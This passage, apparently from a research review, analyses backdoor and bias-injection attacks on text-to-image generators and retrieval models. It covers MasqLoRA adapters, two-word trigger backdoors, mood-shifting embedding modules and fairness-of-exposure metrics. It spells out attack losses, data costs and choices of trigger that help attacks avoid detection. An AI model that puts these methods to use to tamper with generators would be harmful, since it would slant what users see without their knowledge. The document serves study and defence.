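The patches succeeded more often than the changes of object or style, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that the denoiser learns pixels faster than meanings. FID never rose by more than 0.47. But probably few of the ordinary captions were about dogs or motorbikes, so even serious damage to images of those subjects would barely have affected FID.

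FID is useful mainly for comparing models within one study. Struppek and colleagues measured 17.05 for the untouched Stable Diffusion v1.4, while Zhai and colleagues measured 12.97 for the same model, although both used 10,000 COCO captions. That difference of about four points is several times larger than the effect of any of these backdoors on FID.

The object backdoor also affected words that were not in its training captions. Given the trigger and "puppy", the generator drew a kitten. This is one published example, but it is consistent with how the denoiser works, which receives embeddings, and the embedding of "puppy" is close to that of "dog".

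Ordinary words were a less reliable trigger at first. When the trigger was "I love diffusion", the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of those words. Zhai and colleagues fixed this by including incomplete and misplaced versions of the phrase among the ordinary prompts, so the denoiser learned to ignore them.

Users who download a generator often train it further on their own pictures. After 10,000 steps of this, the landscape patch still appeared and closely matched the attacker's image. It disappeared quickly when the training paired the trigger, in its usual position, with ordinary pictures, but users can do this only if they know the trigger.

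### Adapters

All these attacks require the victim to accept a tampered version of a main component. Many users instead keep a well-known generator and add LoRA adapters from sites such as Civitai, where popular adapters have hundreds of thousands of downloads.

An adapter leaves each original matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the generator computes with W + BA. If W is 768 × 768, it contains about 590,000 numbers. If B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, the adapter stores 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. This small size makes adapters easy to share but limits how complicated a change they can make.

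The attacker in *When LoRA Betrays* publishes an adapter that does something useful, such as drawing a particular kind of car well. Some of its training pictures show a cat with the caption "cool car". When Lyu and colleagues used ordinary training on such a mixture, "cool car" produced the attacker's object only 5.4% of the time. "Car" and "cool car" have similar embeddings but call for very different pictures, and the adapter has little capacity to separate them. The factor 1/√(1 − s²) expresses the same difficulty for a direct edit.

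Their method, MasqLoRA, adds a loss that acts on the trigger's embedding:

(1 − similarity to "cat")² + (1 + similarity to "car")².

It pulls "cool car" towards "cat" and away from "car". A second change gives more weight to the early denoising steps for the attacker's pictures, because those steps determine the overall layout and later ones fill in detail.

An exact match between the trigger and the target does not minimize the loss, although Lyu and colleagues describe the result as making the trigger a precise alias of the target. Suppose "cat" is the target and its similarity to "car" is 0.6. A perfect copy of "cat" then gives a loss of (1 + 0.6)² = 2.56. An embedding with a similarity of only 0.5 to "cat" and −0.39 to "car" gives a loss of 0.62, so training can lower the loss by moving the trigger away from "car" even if it matches "cat" less closely. The attack works anyway, probably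 because the adapter also trains the denoiser on pictures of cats. When Lyu and colleagues gave this loss too much weight, the plain word "car" began to produce cats.

The tests used three targets (a cat, a dog and a plane), and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, identified what each picture showed. The results below are for Stable Diffusion v1.5, with CLIPScore measured for "a photo of a car".

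| Version | Success rate, % | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched generator | 0 | 33.12 |
| BadT2I | 75.2 | 28.45 |
| EvilEdit | 98.3 | 28.31 |
| Ordinary adapter | 0 | 32.36 |
| Adapter trained on the mixture | 5.4 | 32.26 |
| MasqLoRA | 99.8 | 31.42 |

MasqLoRA should be compared with the ordinary adapter, because adding any adapter changes the pictures. It lost 0.94 points in that comparison. Lyu and colleagues also report FID, but they compared MasqLoRA with the ordinary adapter, and BadT2I and EvilEdit with the untouched generator, so the FID figures do not show which method preserves quality better.

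The MasqLoRA adapter had 28 million weights, compared with 15 million for the one trained on the mixture and 11 million for the ordinary one. The extra capacity could explain some of MasqLoRA's success, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, since success was also low when MasqLoRA was trained without the loss on the trigger's embedding.

Adapters for artistic styles were harder to corrupt. Here the trigger was "high-quality", which people often add to prompts, and the target was disturbing content such as violence. Success rates ranged from 75.1% to 88.1% across six styles and six kinds of content.

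Users often combine several adapters, which might weaken a backdoor in one of them. With four tampered object adapters loaded together, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% and CLIPScore from 31.22 to 27.3. With four tampered style adapters, the success rate fell from 81.4% to 65.5% and CLIPScore from 30.6 to 23.4. The backdoors may not have caused the drop in quality, because harmless adapters can also interfere with one another, and Lyu and colleagues give no figures for four harmless adapters. Users are also more likely to combine one tampered adapter with three harmless ones, which these figures don't cover.

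### What each part controls, and where the change travels

| Part | What the attacker can control | What else the change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Which words the text encoder receives | Other systems that load the same tokenizer file |
| Text encoder | Anything that a prompt can describe | Other generators, image search and classifiers that use the encoder |
| Cross-attention matrices | What a chosen phrase contributes to the picture | Copies and retrained versions of the same denoiser |
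| Whole denoiser | Objects, styles, and exact pixels in a fixed place | Copies and retrained versions of the same denoiser |
| Adapter | Objects and styles, within a small number of weights | Every compatible generator to which a user adds it |

A backdoor in the text encoder spreads furthest because so many systems use CLIP. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 whole-prompt backdoors into an image search tool without altering the encoder further. They then searched billions of pictures for an oil painting of a boat on a lake, changing one character of the query each time. The tool returned pictures close to the attacker's 32 target texts. This is an informal example with no reported success rate, but it is consistent with the much larger effect that BadTextTower had on searches and rankings.

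A backdoor in the denoiser affects only the generator, because search tools do not load the denoiser. Replacing the text encoder with a clean copy removes the Rickrolling backdoor completely but does not remove one in the denoiser. An adapter is the easiest part to remove, unless the user has merged it into the main weights. It is also the easiest to spread, because users can add it without replacing anything they already trust.

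The decoder, which turns the finished latent into pixels, is a less promising target for these attacks because, in Stable Diffusion, it never receives the prompt. A tampered decoder could stamp a logo on every image, but to respond to a particular word in the prompt, it would have to detect that word's effect on the image it is decoding.

### Newer generators

The results above for Rickrolling, BadT2I and EvilEdit come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both from 2022. Of the attacks described here, MasqLoRA has the clearest result on a later model. It reached 99.6% on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger generator from 2023. Its CLIPScore for ordinary cars on that model was 32.01, compared with 32.61 for an ordinary adapter.

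Stable Diffusion XL has two text encoders, and MasqLoRA trains its adapter to redirect both. If an attacker tampered with only one, the other would still encode the user's real request, so a 2022 attack on a single encoder might produce a mixture of what the user requested and what the attacker intended.

Newer generators often replace the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Li and colleagues, who developed a detector for backdoored prompts, ran the Rickrolling attack on one of these diffusion transformers, Stable Diffusion 3.5, and also tested their detector on another, PixArt-α. Their results show how well detectors separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones, but not how often the trigger produced the attacker's picture, so it is unclear whether the attack works as well on these models as on older ones.

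Attackers should still be able to change the text encoder in any generator that uses a ready-made one. EvilEdit would need more adaptation for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which processes words and image together in joint attention layers. Word embeddings change from layer to layer there, so an attacker could no longer rely on one fixed embedding for the trigger.

### How visible the change is

A user who asks for a car and gets a cat will notice the error immediately, but may not suspect tampering, because untampered generators also make mistakes. The user will probably try again, and a high attack success rate then makes the tampering easier to notice. At 99.8%, three attempts with the same prompt all produce the wrong image 99% of the time. At the 65.8% that Zhai and colleagues measured for dogs and cats, this happens only 28% of the time, which looks more like an unreliable generator.

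The choice of trigger creates a similar problem. If "cool car" sets off the backdoor in a popular adapter, many people will see the cats it produces and some will complain on the download page. Using an invisible character as the trigger avoids this, but the attacker then needs a way to get it into prompts. Visibility matters less if the aim is to shock, because the harm is done before anyone investigates. Struppek and colleagues point out that a single violent or explicit image can distress some people.

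Other changes are easier to overlook. A small patch in a corner could pass for a logo, and a user who didn't specify a style may accept a watercolour. Turning a motorbike into a bicycle is less noticeable than turning a car into a cat. An attacker who wants to influence people over many pictures has good reason to make even subtler changes that keep everything the user asked for, as in the burger scenario, where the only addition is a brand.

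## Image generators that add details nobody asked for

A prompt specifies only a small part of a picture. "A president writing a letter" specifies a person and an activity, but the generator has to choose the person's age, hair, clothes and expression, and the colour of the wall. An attacker who changes only those choices can slant the picture and still give users everything they asked for.

In an early case, Vice and colleagues tampered with an image generator so that it produced branded burgers. One later attack adds a detail the attacker chose when two ordinary words appear in the same prompt. Another makes every picture slightly gloomier or more cheerful.

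### Why a slanted picture can match its prompt

A generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and some details turn up more often than others. Let a be a detail that the prompt leaves open, such as whether the president is bald. The chance of any particular picture is then

p(picture | prompt) = Σ p(a | prompt) · p(picture | prompt, a),

where the sum runs over the possible versions of the detail. The first factor is how often each version appears. The second describes what pictures with that version look like. An attack on unspecified details changes the first factor and leaves the second alone, so every picture it produces is one that the original generator could also have drawn. If an untampered generator makes the president bald 12% of the time and a tampered one does so 65% of the time, nobody can tell from one bald president which of them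 drew it.

Such a change barely affects CLIPScore, because the added detail is not in the prompt. Suppose pictures of bald presidents score 19.6 on average and other pictures score 19.8. Raising the share of bald presidents from 12% to 65% then lowers the average score from 19.78 to 19.67.

Untampered generators also fill in details unevenly. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* describes a language model that searches for prompts that don't mention attributes such as gender but still produce images skewed on those attributes. The search found previously undocumented biases in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in a generator that its developers had already tried to debias. A tester therefore needs to know how often an untampered generator adds a recurring detail before blaming an attacker for it.

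### A trigger made of two ordinary words

*Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors triggered by a pair of common words, a noun with a verb or an adjective. In one example, a prompt containing both "president" and "writing" produces a bald president in a red tie. Either word alone should leave the image unchanged.

The attacker takes a ready-made generator and trains it further on three groups of captioned pictures.

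| Words in the caption | What the pictures show | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "president" and "writing" | a bald president in a red tie | 400 |
| "president" only | ordinary presidents | 400 |
| "writing" only | ordinary scenes of writing | 400 |

The captions in the first group omit the baldness and the tie, so the generator can only link those details to the remaining words. The denoiser lowers its training loss by predicting the kind of picture that usually goes with a caption, and every picture that goes with this pair of words shows the same bald man. If the captions mentioned the details, the generator, which can already draw baldness and ties, could link them to the words that name them and would learn nothing new about presidents who write.

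The generator learns from the one-word pictures to add the detail only when a prompt contains both words. Suppose 10% of the one-word pictures of presidents happen to have the detail. Then 440 of the 800 training pictures of presidents have it, and a generator that ignored the word "writing" would draw it for about 55% of presidents. That rate is too low for captions with both words and too high for the others, so the generator can lower its loss by using the word "writing". When Naseh and colleagues added more one-word pictures to the training set, the detail appeared less often for prompts with only one of the words.

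The omission also helps the pictures pass a common filter. Developers who gather training data from the web often discard pairs in which the caption does not match the picture. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, includes only pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.3. A filter like this can catch attacks that caption a picture of one thing as another, but here each caption is true and only incomplete, as nearly all captions are. About 78% of the generated pairs passed the 0.3 threshold, and the attacker drops the rest.

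### What 400 pictures cost

An attacker would struggle to collect such pictures from the web. Naseh and colleagues found 1,005 captions in LAION-400M that contained both "president" and "writing", but only one of the matching pictures had the intended detail. Seven captions contained both "professor" and "cinematic", and none of their pictures was suitable.

They therefore had GPT-4 write the prompts and Midjourney, a commercial image generator, draw the pictures. About 500 generations at two or three cents each yielded 400 usable pictures, for $10 to $15. The text cost another $2.80, for a total of $12.80 to $17.80. The final version, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), puts the cost at $10 to $15.

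The itemised estimate covers the 400 altered pictures but not the 800 ordinary ones or the computing needed to train a generator. An attacker can avoid paying for the computing by posting the pictures online and waiting for a developer to collect them, but then can't control what else goes into the training set. Naseh and colleagues tested the effect of dilution by mixing the 400 pictures into training sets of up to 200,000, and they made up 0.2% of the largest set. The detail still appeared at well above its ordinary rate. When they trained a tampered generator further on up to 50,000 clean examples, the detail appeared less often as the number of examples grew, but still more often than its ordinary rate.

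### From one prompt to 300

In the first test, Naseh and colleagues wrote one short prompt for each of six backdoors and generated 1,000 pictures from each prompt. The chosen detail appeared in about 93% of pictures on average. They then tried 300 prompts of varied length for each backdoor, with 20 pictures per prompt. The detail appeared in 63% of these pictures on average, and the highest rate for any backdoor was 80.77%.

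The table gives the results for the varied prompts that contained both words, as percentages of pictures with the detail.

| Trigger words | What the backdoor changes | Generator | Tampered | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | baldness and a red tie | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 12.0 |
| Chinese, eating | the person's age | Stable Diffusion XL | 68.8 | 43.9 |
| professor, cinematic | the person's gender | Stable Diffusion XL | 68.5 | 8.58 |
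| president, writing | the colour of the wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 50.2 | 13.5 |
| doctor, reading | the person's skin colour | Stable Diffusion 2 | 80.8 | 18.2 |
| Einstein, writing | a top hat | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.4 | 6.9 |

Even for the same backdoor, the rate fell steeply from the first test to the second, from 74.3% to 47.4% for Einstein's hat. This is probably because the two trigger words make up much of a short prompt but have less influence in a long one, which contains a dozen other instructions about the setting, clothes and style.

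The single-prompt test also lacks a comparison with the clean generator, which matters for the backdoor on "Chinese" and "eating" (second row of the table). With one fixed prompt, this backdoor succeeded in 100% of pictures. But on varied prompts with these words, the clean generator already draws people of the chosen age in 43.9% of its pictures, so the backdoor added only 25 points. The backdoor on "professor" and "cinematic" added 60 points on varied prompts, although both backdoors succeeded at almost the same rate.

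Naseh and colleagues summarise the effect as a four- to eightfold increase, which is true of four of the six backdoors. The increase was 3.7-fold for the wall-colour backdoor and only 1.6-fold for the age backdoor.

CLIPScore changed by at most 0.1 in each of the six cases. For the president with the red tie, it fell from 19.8 to 19.7. The attack's design should produce this result, because the training pictures matched their captions and the test prompts left the detail open. This is good evidence that a tester who relies on CLIPScore will miss the tampering, but weaker evidence about overall picture quality, because CLIPScore is not designed to detect flaws such as an awkward hand or a blurred background.

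All these rates depend on LLaVA, an open model that answered a yes-or-no question about each picture, such as whether a top hat was visible. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers with those of human reviewers on 500 pictures for each of two backdoors. The answers matched for 97.6% of the skin-colour pictures and 90.4% of the hat pictures. The overall rate for hats was 73.4% by either method, so LLaVA's false positives and false negatives must have cancelled out. The comparison did not cover age, and people would probably disagree more about whether someone looks old.

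### When only one of the words appears

The tampered generator is supposed to add the detail only when a prompt contains both words, but it often did so with just one. For "professor" and "cinematic", prompts with only one of the two words produced the detail in 48.8% of pictures on average, compared with 15.25% for the clean generator. The next table gives the rates for each word.

| Trigger words | First word only, tampered | First word only, clean | Second word only, tampered | Second word only, clean |
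|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing (baldness and tie) | 18.6 | 8.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Chinese, eating | 42.6 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| professor, cinematic | 59.7 | 14.7 | 37.9 | 15.8 |
| president, writing (wall) | 20.4 | 19.4 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| doctor, reading | 33.9 | 16.6 | 31.1 | 9.8 |
| Einstein, writing | 13.4 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

The detail appeared in 59.7% of images when the prompt contained "professor" alone, not far below the 68.5% for both words. By the earlier calculation, a generator that ignored "cinematic" would draw the detail for about 57% of professors (all 400 of the altered training pictures, plus about 15% of the 400 ordinary ones). So this generator seems to have learned little about "cinematic". Perhaps the word was a poor choice, because it describes the look of a picture rather than the person in it. The backdoor on "president" and "writing" worked much more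 as intended, with 18.6% for "president" alone and 64.6% for both. Naseh and colleagues list the leak as a limitation and leave open which kinds of word cause it.

When one trigger word alone makes the detail more common, the tampering affects more images but is easier to detect. Attackers use two words so that a tester who doesn't know them has too many combinations to try. With 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, there are a million pairs. But a tester who tried only the 1,000 nouns would reach "professor", for which the tampered generator draws the detail four times as often as the clean one. For prompts with neither word, the rise was at most 1.9 points.

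### A gloomier direction for every prompt

*Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that inserts a small module between the text encoder and the denoiser, without changing the generator's own weights. The module needs no trigger and shifts the embeddings of every prompt in a direction the attacker calculated beforehand, such as towards a negative mood. A woman who would have been smiling might look serious, or an orderly street might look crowded. The researchers also show pictures with cultural, religious and gender slants, but they measured only mood.

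Huang and colleagues are most concerned about a service provider who switches the module on only for some users, selected for instance by network address. The same prompts would then produce slightly gloomier pictures for people in one country than for people in another.

To find the direction, a language model writes 200 neutral captions about people, then rewrites each by adding adjectives that darken the mood. The text encoder turns both versions into embeddings, and the direction is the average difference:

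v = (1/N) Σ (gloomy captionᵢ − neutral captionᵢ).

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, every prompt becomes 77 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, so v has 78,848 entries. The restriction to adjectives matters because when the language model could rewrite the captions freely, it also changed the sentence structure. Those differences ended up in the average and distorted the pictures.

The cross-attention formula helps explain how a shift like this can change a picture's mood while keeping its composition. Suppose, to simplify, that the module added the same vector u to all 77 embeddings. Every key would then change by the same amount, which would add the same number to a given location's score for every word. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the attention weights would stay the same, and the part of the picture that drew on "boat" would still do so. Every value would also change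 by W·u, where W is the matrix that produces the values. Since the weights add up to one, the layer's output would change by exactly W·u at every location. The real direction differs between positions in the prompt, and later layers build on the altered output, so some of the composition does change.

### Fitting the shift to the prompt

One fixed shift is too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and the attacker had only two captions.

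| Caption | Shift that its own rewriting produced | Average shift | Factors that correct the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man waits at a station | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.67 and 1 |
| Children play in a park | (0.4, −0.1) | (0.3, −0.1) | 1.33 and 1 |

The average overshoots for the man and falls short for the children. Huang and colleagues therefore train a small network that reads the prompt's embeddings and produces factors like those in the last column. The training loss is

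(1/N) Σ |own shiftᵢ − factorsᵢ ⊙ v|²,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The network can only stretch or shrink what is already in the average. If half the captions need +0.2 in some entry and the other half need −0.2, the average is zero there, and no factor can bring the change back.

They tested the module on 1,000 neutral COCO captions about people and used 5,000 pictures to calculate FID. LLaVA compared the original and altered pictures side by side, each pair generated from the same starting noise, and rated the altered one as more negative, more positive or about the same. The first row is an unaltered control.

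| Version | More negative, % | More positive, % | Same, % | Similarity to original picture | Similarity to prompt | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 14.4 | 6.7 | 78.9 | 1.00 | 0.363 | 39.3 |
| Negative adjectives added to the prompt | 89.1 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.74 | 0.346 | 40.1 |
| Average shift | 82.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 | 0.81 | 0.360 | 39.2 |
| Shift fitted to the prompt | 80.2 | 12.8 | 7.0 | 0.88 | 0.364 | 39.1 |

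Fitting the shift to the prompt lowered the success rate by two percentage points but kept the pictures noticeably closer to the originals. Neither the match with the prompt nor FID got worse. The module for positive moods worked about as well, with 83.7% of pictures judged more positive, though those pictures differed a little more from the originals. The attack needs few captions, and the negative module still succeeded in 63% of cases with 50 pairs instead of 200.

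### How reliable is the judge?

The two pictures in the control row are identical (similarity 1.00), but LLaVA still rated one more negative or more positive than the other in 21.1% of cases. That error rate is a problem, but it can't account for a rise from 14.4% to 80.2%.

The control result matters more on Stable Diffusion XL, where LLaVA judged the second of two identical pictures more positive in 46.9% of cases. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the generator, which they say tends to draw cheerful pictures by default. Even if it does, that can't make a picture more cheerful than an identical copy, so the error is probably LLaVA's. With the negative module in place, LLaVA judged 35.1% of pictures of people more negative and 33.4% more positive. The first figure is far above the control's 1.7%, so the module had some effect. But LLaVA judged nearly as many pictures more positive as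 more negative, which is weak evidence that the module controls mood.

Results were mixed on other types of generator. On MUSE, which uses no diffusion, the negative share rose from 10.8% to 91.2%. On Flux, a newer diffusion-style generator, the positive share also rose, from 21.2% to 34.4%, even though the module was supposed to make pictures gloomier. LLaVA had instructions to look for every visible difference before comparing the moods, so it may have detected that a picture had changed and sometimes guessed the direction of the mood change.

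Huang and colleagues calculated the direction from captions about people, but it had a larger measured effect on pictures of animals and scenery. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, LLaVA rated 95.1% of the animal pictures and 89.2% of the scenery more negative, against 80.2% for people. On Stable Diffusion XL, the figures were 96.4% for animals and 92.2% for scenery, against 35.1% for people. It would be odd if a direction learned from people worked best on other subjects. A worn kerb or a drooping ear may be easier to detect than a slightly more serious face. LLaVA also received differently worded questions for the three subjects, which could explain part of the gap.

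### What 24 people saw

Huang and colleagues also showed 24 people 20 pairs of pictures each, with one original and one altered picture in every pair. Participants first picked the picture more likely to contain an implanted bias, then the one that better reflected a stated bias, such as a negative mood. They could also answer "not sure". The figures are percentages of answers.

| Question | Version | Altered picture | Original picture | Not sure |
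|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which contains an implanted bias? | adjectives in the prompt | 57.5 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| | average shift | 47.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| | fitted shift | 35.8 | 35.7 | 28.5 |
| Which is more negative? | adjectives in the prompt | 75.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| | average shift | 72.8 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| | fitted shift | 67.3 | 8.9 | 23.8 |

With the fitted shift, people could not tell which picture had been altered, but they picked the altered one as gloomier more than seven times as often as the original. These human judgments support LLaVA's evaluation of the main experiment. People can notice the gloom without suspecting tampering because serious faces are common in photographs.

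In one respect, the attack was easier to detect in the test than it would be in real use, because participants could compare the image with the original, which users never see. Someone who asks for a woman on a tennis court and gets one who looks a little stern can't know that an untampered model would have made her look calm.

### A rare rule and a broad tilt

The backdoor built by Naseh and colleagues has a strong effect, but only on prompts that contain particular words. The detail it adds is easy to identify, so a user who generates ten pictures of a president writing may start to wonder about the red ties. Naseh and colleagues recognize this risk and argue that an attacker should raise the rate at which the detail appears but keep it well below 100%.

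It is uncertain how often users would trigger such a backdoor. The attack depends on people typing both trigger words by accident. Each word is common, but Naseh and colleagues searched two large collections of real prompts and found too few with both words to use, so GPT-4 wrote all the two-word test prompts. In LAION-400M, about one caption in 400,000 contains both "president" and "writing". If prompts were similar, a service that generated a million images a day would generate two or three from prompts with both words, and the backdoor would add its detail to one or two of them. An attacker could choose a more common pair, but then more users might notice.

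The mood module acts on every picture. A service that used it on a million pictures a day would slightly shift nearly all of them. No single picture would look wrong, and there would be no list of words to search for. The slant would appear only in the average, so someone would have to compare many pictures with those of a clean generator to see it.

The module is easier to find than altered weights in one way, because anyone who downloads the generator and compares its parts with the published design will see an extra component between the text encoder and the denoiser. Customers of an online service can't make that comparison. They also can't rely on tools that correct a generator's natural biases. *AutoDebias*, a study of defences, reports that these tools struggle with biases injected deliberately.

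*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) inserts logos into existing training pictures so that they blend in with the scene. Generators trained on these pictures then draw the logo without any trigger word. Such an attack reaches many more users than one that depends on a two-word rule, but anyone who knows which logo to look for can recognise it in the generated pictures.

Users can also avoid an added detail more easily than an overall tilt. Many services offer four pictures for each prompt. If each picture independently had a 64.6% chance of containing the detail, at least one of the four would lack it 83% of the time, so a user who disliked it could usually pick a picture without it. Choosing among the four helps much less if all of them are slightly gloomy.

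### Do slanted pictures change anyone's mind?

Both studies present their attacks as a way to influence people, but neither measured any influence. The worry is reasonable, since advertisers and propagandists have long relied on pictures.

Naseh and colleagues leave the effect on users' beliefs to future work. They cite experiments in which writing assistants with a built-in opinion shifted their users' views, but someone who accepts a suggested sentence adds an opinion to their own writing, which is different from getting a picture with an unrequested tie. Naseh and colleagues also assume that users overlook details they did not ask for as long as the picture matches the prompt. CLIPScore can measure how well the picture matches, but not what a person notices.

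Huang and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect on viewers, because they asked people. They report that participants had a 67.3% probability of experiencing negative emotions from the altered pictures. But participants were asked which of two pictures better reflected a negative mood, and someone can recognise that a photograph is gloomy without feeling any worse. The answers also don't show whether seeing hundreds of slightly gloomy pictures over months, among thousands from other sources, would change how a person thinks.

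As with BiasRAG's answers, researchers would have to compare people who saw the tampered system's output with people who saw the untampered system's. For a slight tilt in mood, the comparison would need to run for some time. It should also include people who see only the finished pictures, in an advertisement or a news feed, because they didn't write the prompt and don't know which details somebody asked for and which the generator added.

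## How skew and concealment are measured

Anyone testing a model for tampering needs to find out whether the attacker's content comes up more often than it otherwise would, whether other inputs still give the same results, who loses by the change, and whether a user or tester would notice. Most experiments report one attack success rate and one clean score, such as accuracy or CLIPScore, so the clean score is the only evidence that other inputs are unaffected and that nobody would notice. Few experiments measure who loses.

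### One attack, several success rates

The term "attack success rate" also covers attacks that don't change the model. *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval* (Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) presents FairLess, which adds slightly altered photographs to an image collection. A search for a woman playing football might then return a picture of a man playing football. A search counts as a success for the attacker if at least one altered picture is among the top k results. Other experiments define success quite differently.

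| Experiment | What counts as success | How the result is expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | At least one planted passage in the top five | Share of questions |
| Liu and colleagues | Each of five planted passages that reaches the top five | Average count, 0 to 5 |
| Cheng and colleagues | The answer exactly matches the attacker's | Share of questions |
| Bagwe and colleagues | The answer contains a listed word | Rise over the untampered system |
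| Xiang and colleagues | A target picture ranks first | Rise over the same query without the trigger |
| Lazzaro and colleagues | At least one altered picture in the top k | Share of queries |
| Zhai and colleagues | A trained classifier finds the change | Share of pictures |
| Naseh and colleagues | LLaVA finds the added detail | Share of pictures |
| Huang and colleagues | LLaVA rates the altered picture as gloomier | Share of pairs |

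The same outcome can score anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on the measure. Suppose an attacker plants five passages for each of 100 queries, and for every query exactly one of them reaches fifth place. The attack scores 100% on Long and colleagues' measure, 1.00 out of 5 on Liu and colleagues' measure, and zero on a measure based on first place.

The cut-off alone can make a large difference. Lazzaro and colleagues tested FairLess on BLIP-2, a model that matches images and text, using a scoring method the attacker had not prepared for. They added one altered picture for each query to a collection of 3,000. The altered picture ranked first for 14.7% of queries and in the top five for 73.0%, and either figure could be reported as the attack success rate.

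The measures also differ in whether they subtract the skew that would occur without tampering. Those that don't make the backdoor triggered by "Chinese" and "eating" look far stronger than it is. Reporting the increase as a ratio can also mislead, because a change from 1% to 8% is eightfold but affects only seven more pictures in 100.

### Exposure

Counting how many passages reach the top five treats all five places alike, but people look at the first result far more than the fifth. Exposure takes this into account by giving each place a weight for the attention it is likely to receive. A common choice is

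weight = 1 / log₂(1 + rank),

which gives 1.00 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third, 0.43 for fourth and 0.39 for fifth. A group's exposure is the sum of the weights of the places its items occupy.

Take four equally relevant items, two from group A and two from group B.

| Order | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABAB | 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50 | 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06 | 59% |
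| AABB | 1.00 + 0.63 = 1.63 | 0.50 + 0.43 = 0.93 | 64% |

These two orders get the same result on any accuracy score. This is true even of discounted cumulative gain, a standard score for rankings that uses the same weights. It multiplies each item's relevance by the weight of its place and adds up the results, so four items with identical relevance scores give the same total in any order. An attacker who only changes how a model orders near-equal items can therefore move attention from one group to another without lowering the model's accuracy.

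Even the order ABAB favours A, because one group has to come first. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, address this by letting the system vary the order between users. If half the users see ABAB and the other half see BABA, each group receives an average exposure of 1.28. A single ranking of a few items is nearly always uneven, so a tester has to add up exposure over many searches.

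Singh and Joachims describe several standards of fairness. One requires equal average exposure for each group. Another requires exposure in proportion to relevance, so a group whose items are twice as relevant may receive twice the attention. Ordinary ranking can violate both because it turns small differences in relevance into large differences in exposure. Suppose a recruitment site scores the relevance of three candidates from group A at 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three from group B at 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Average relevance is 0.79 for A and 0.76 for B, a gap of 4%. Average exposure is 0.71 for A and 0.39 for B, so A's candidates receive 82% more attention.

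This sensitivity also helps an attacker. A tampered model that added 0.06 to every group B score would rank all three group B candidates above group A and reverse the two exposure figures. All six candidates are nearly equally suitable, so an employer would have little reason to complain about the ranking.

The weights are a convention, and real attention depends on the screen and the task. In RAG, a language model reads the results, and *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that different language models give different weight to each position. Ideally, a tester would measure those weights for the model in use. A passage that the system never passes to the language model has no exposure, but the logarithmic formula would still give it a weight of 0.36 if it ranked sixth.

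### Accuracy and fairness together

Exposure works well for a query such as "a doctor giving a lecture", which many pictures fit equally well. If the query asks for a woman giving a lecture, an even mixture of men and women would be a poor result. Lazzaro and colleagues therefore label each query with the group shown in the picture that it describes, and then calculate two scores for each group:

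- *Accuracy*: the share of queries about the group for which the right picture is in the top k.
- *Attribute match*: the average share of the top k pictures that show the same group as the query.

For each score, the gap is the difference between the two groups. These gaps were measured on untampered models, using photographs labelled as showing men or women, and only the make-up of the collection was changed. The figures below are for the top five results. The version of CLIP used has a transformer as its image encoder, and BLIP-2 ranks by cosine similarity.

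| Model | Men in the collection, % | Overall accuracy, % | Accuracy gap, points | Attribute match gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50 | 52.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| CLIP | 30 | 52.8 | 3.5 | 23.6 |
| CLIP | 70 | 53.4 | 11.3 | 15.1 |
| BLIP-2 | 50 | 81.4 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 30 | 82.0 | 0.7 | 17.1 |
| BLIP-2 | 70 | 81.3 | 9.9 | 11.6 |

Overall accuracy varied by less than one point for either model, while the attribute match gap ranged from 3.7 to 23.6 points for CLIP. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have found almost no difference between the three systems. The attack in this study changes the collection, but the scores would work equally well for comparing a tampered model with the original.

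These measures need a baseline. If 30% of the pictures show men, a system that returned pictures at random would match the query 30% of the time for men and 70% of the time for women, a gap of 40 points. CLIP's gap is smaller, at 23.6 points, so the model partly corrects for the lopsided collection. Untampered models also differ. On the balanced collection, two versions of CLIP that their developers had trained to reduce gender bias had attribute match gaps of 10.6 and 0.9 points.

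The gap is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which group has the advantage. In the CLIP rows, the 23.6-point attribute match gap favours queries about women, and the 15.1-point gap favours queries about men. An attacker could turn a four-point advantage for one group into a four-point advantage for the other without changing the score, so testers should report each group's result as well as the gap.

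Small gaps may also be chance. Each run used 250 queries per group, which gives the accuracy gap a standard error of about 4.5 points when accuracy is near 50%. Averaging the three runs would reduce that to about 2.6 points if the runs were independent. The 3.3-point gap could then easily be chance, but the 11.3-point gap is unlikely to be.

For RAG, a tester can pair the two kinds of score in the same way, by recording how often the answers for each group are right and how often they are slanted. BiasRAG shows why both are needed, because its success rate looked excellent even though it lost 2 to 8 points of ordinary accuracy.

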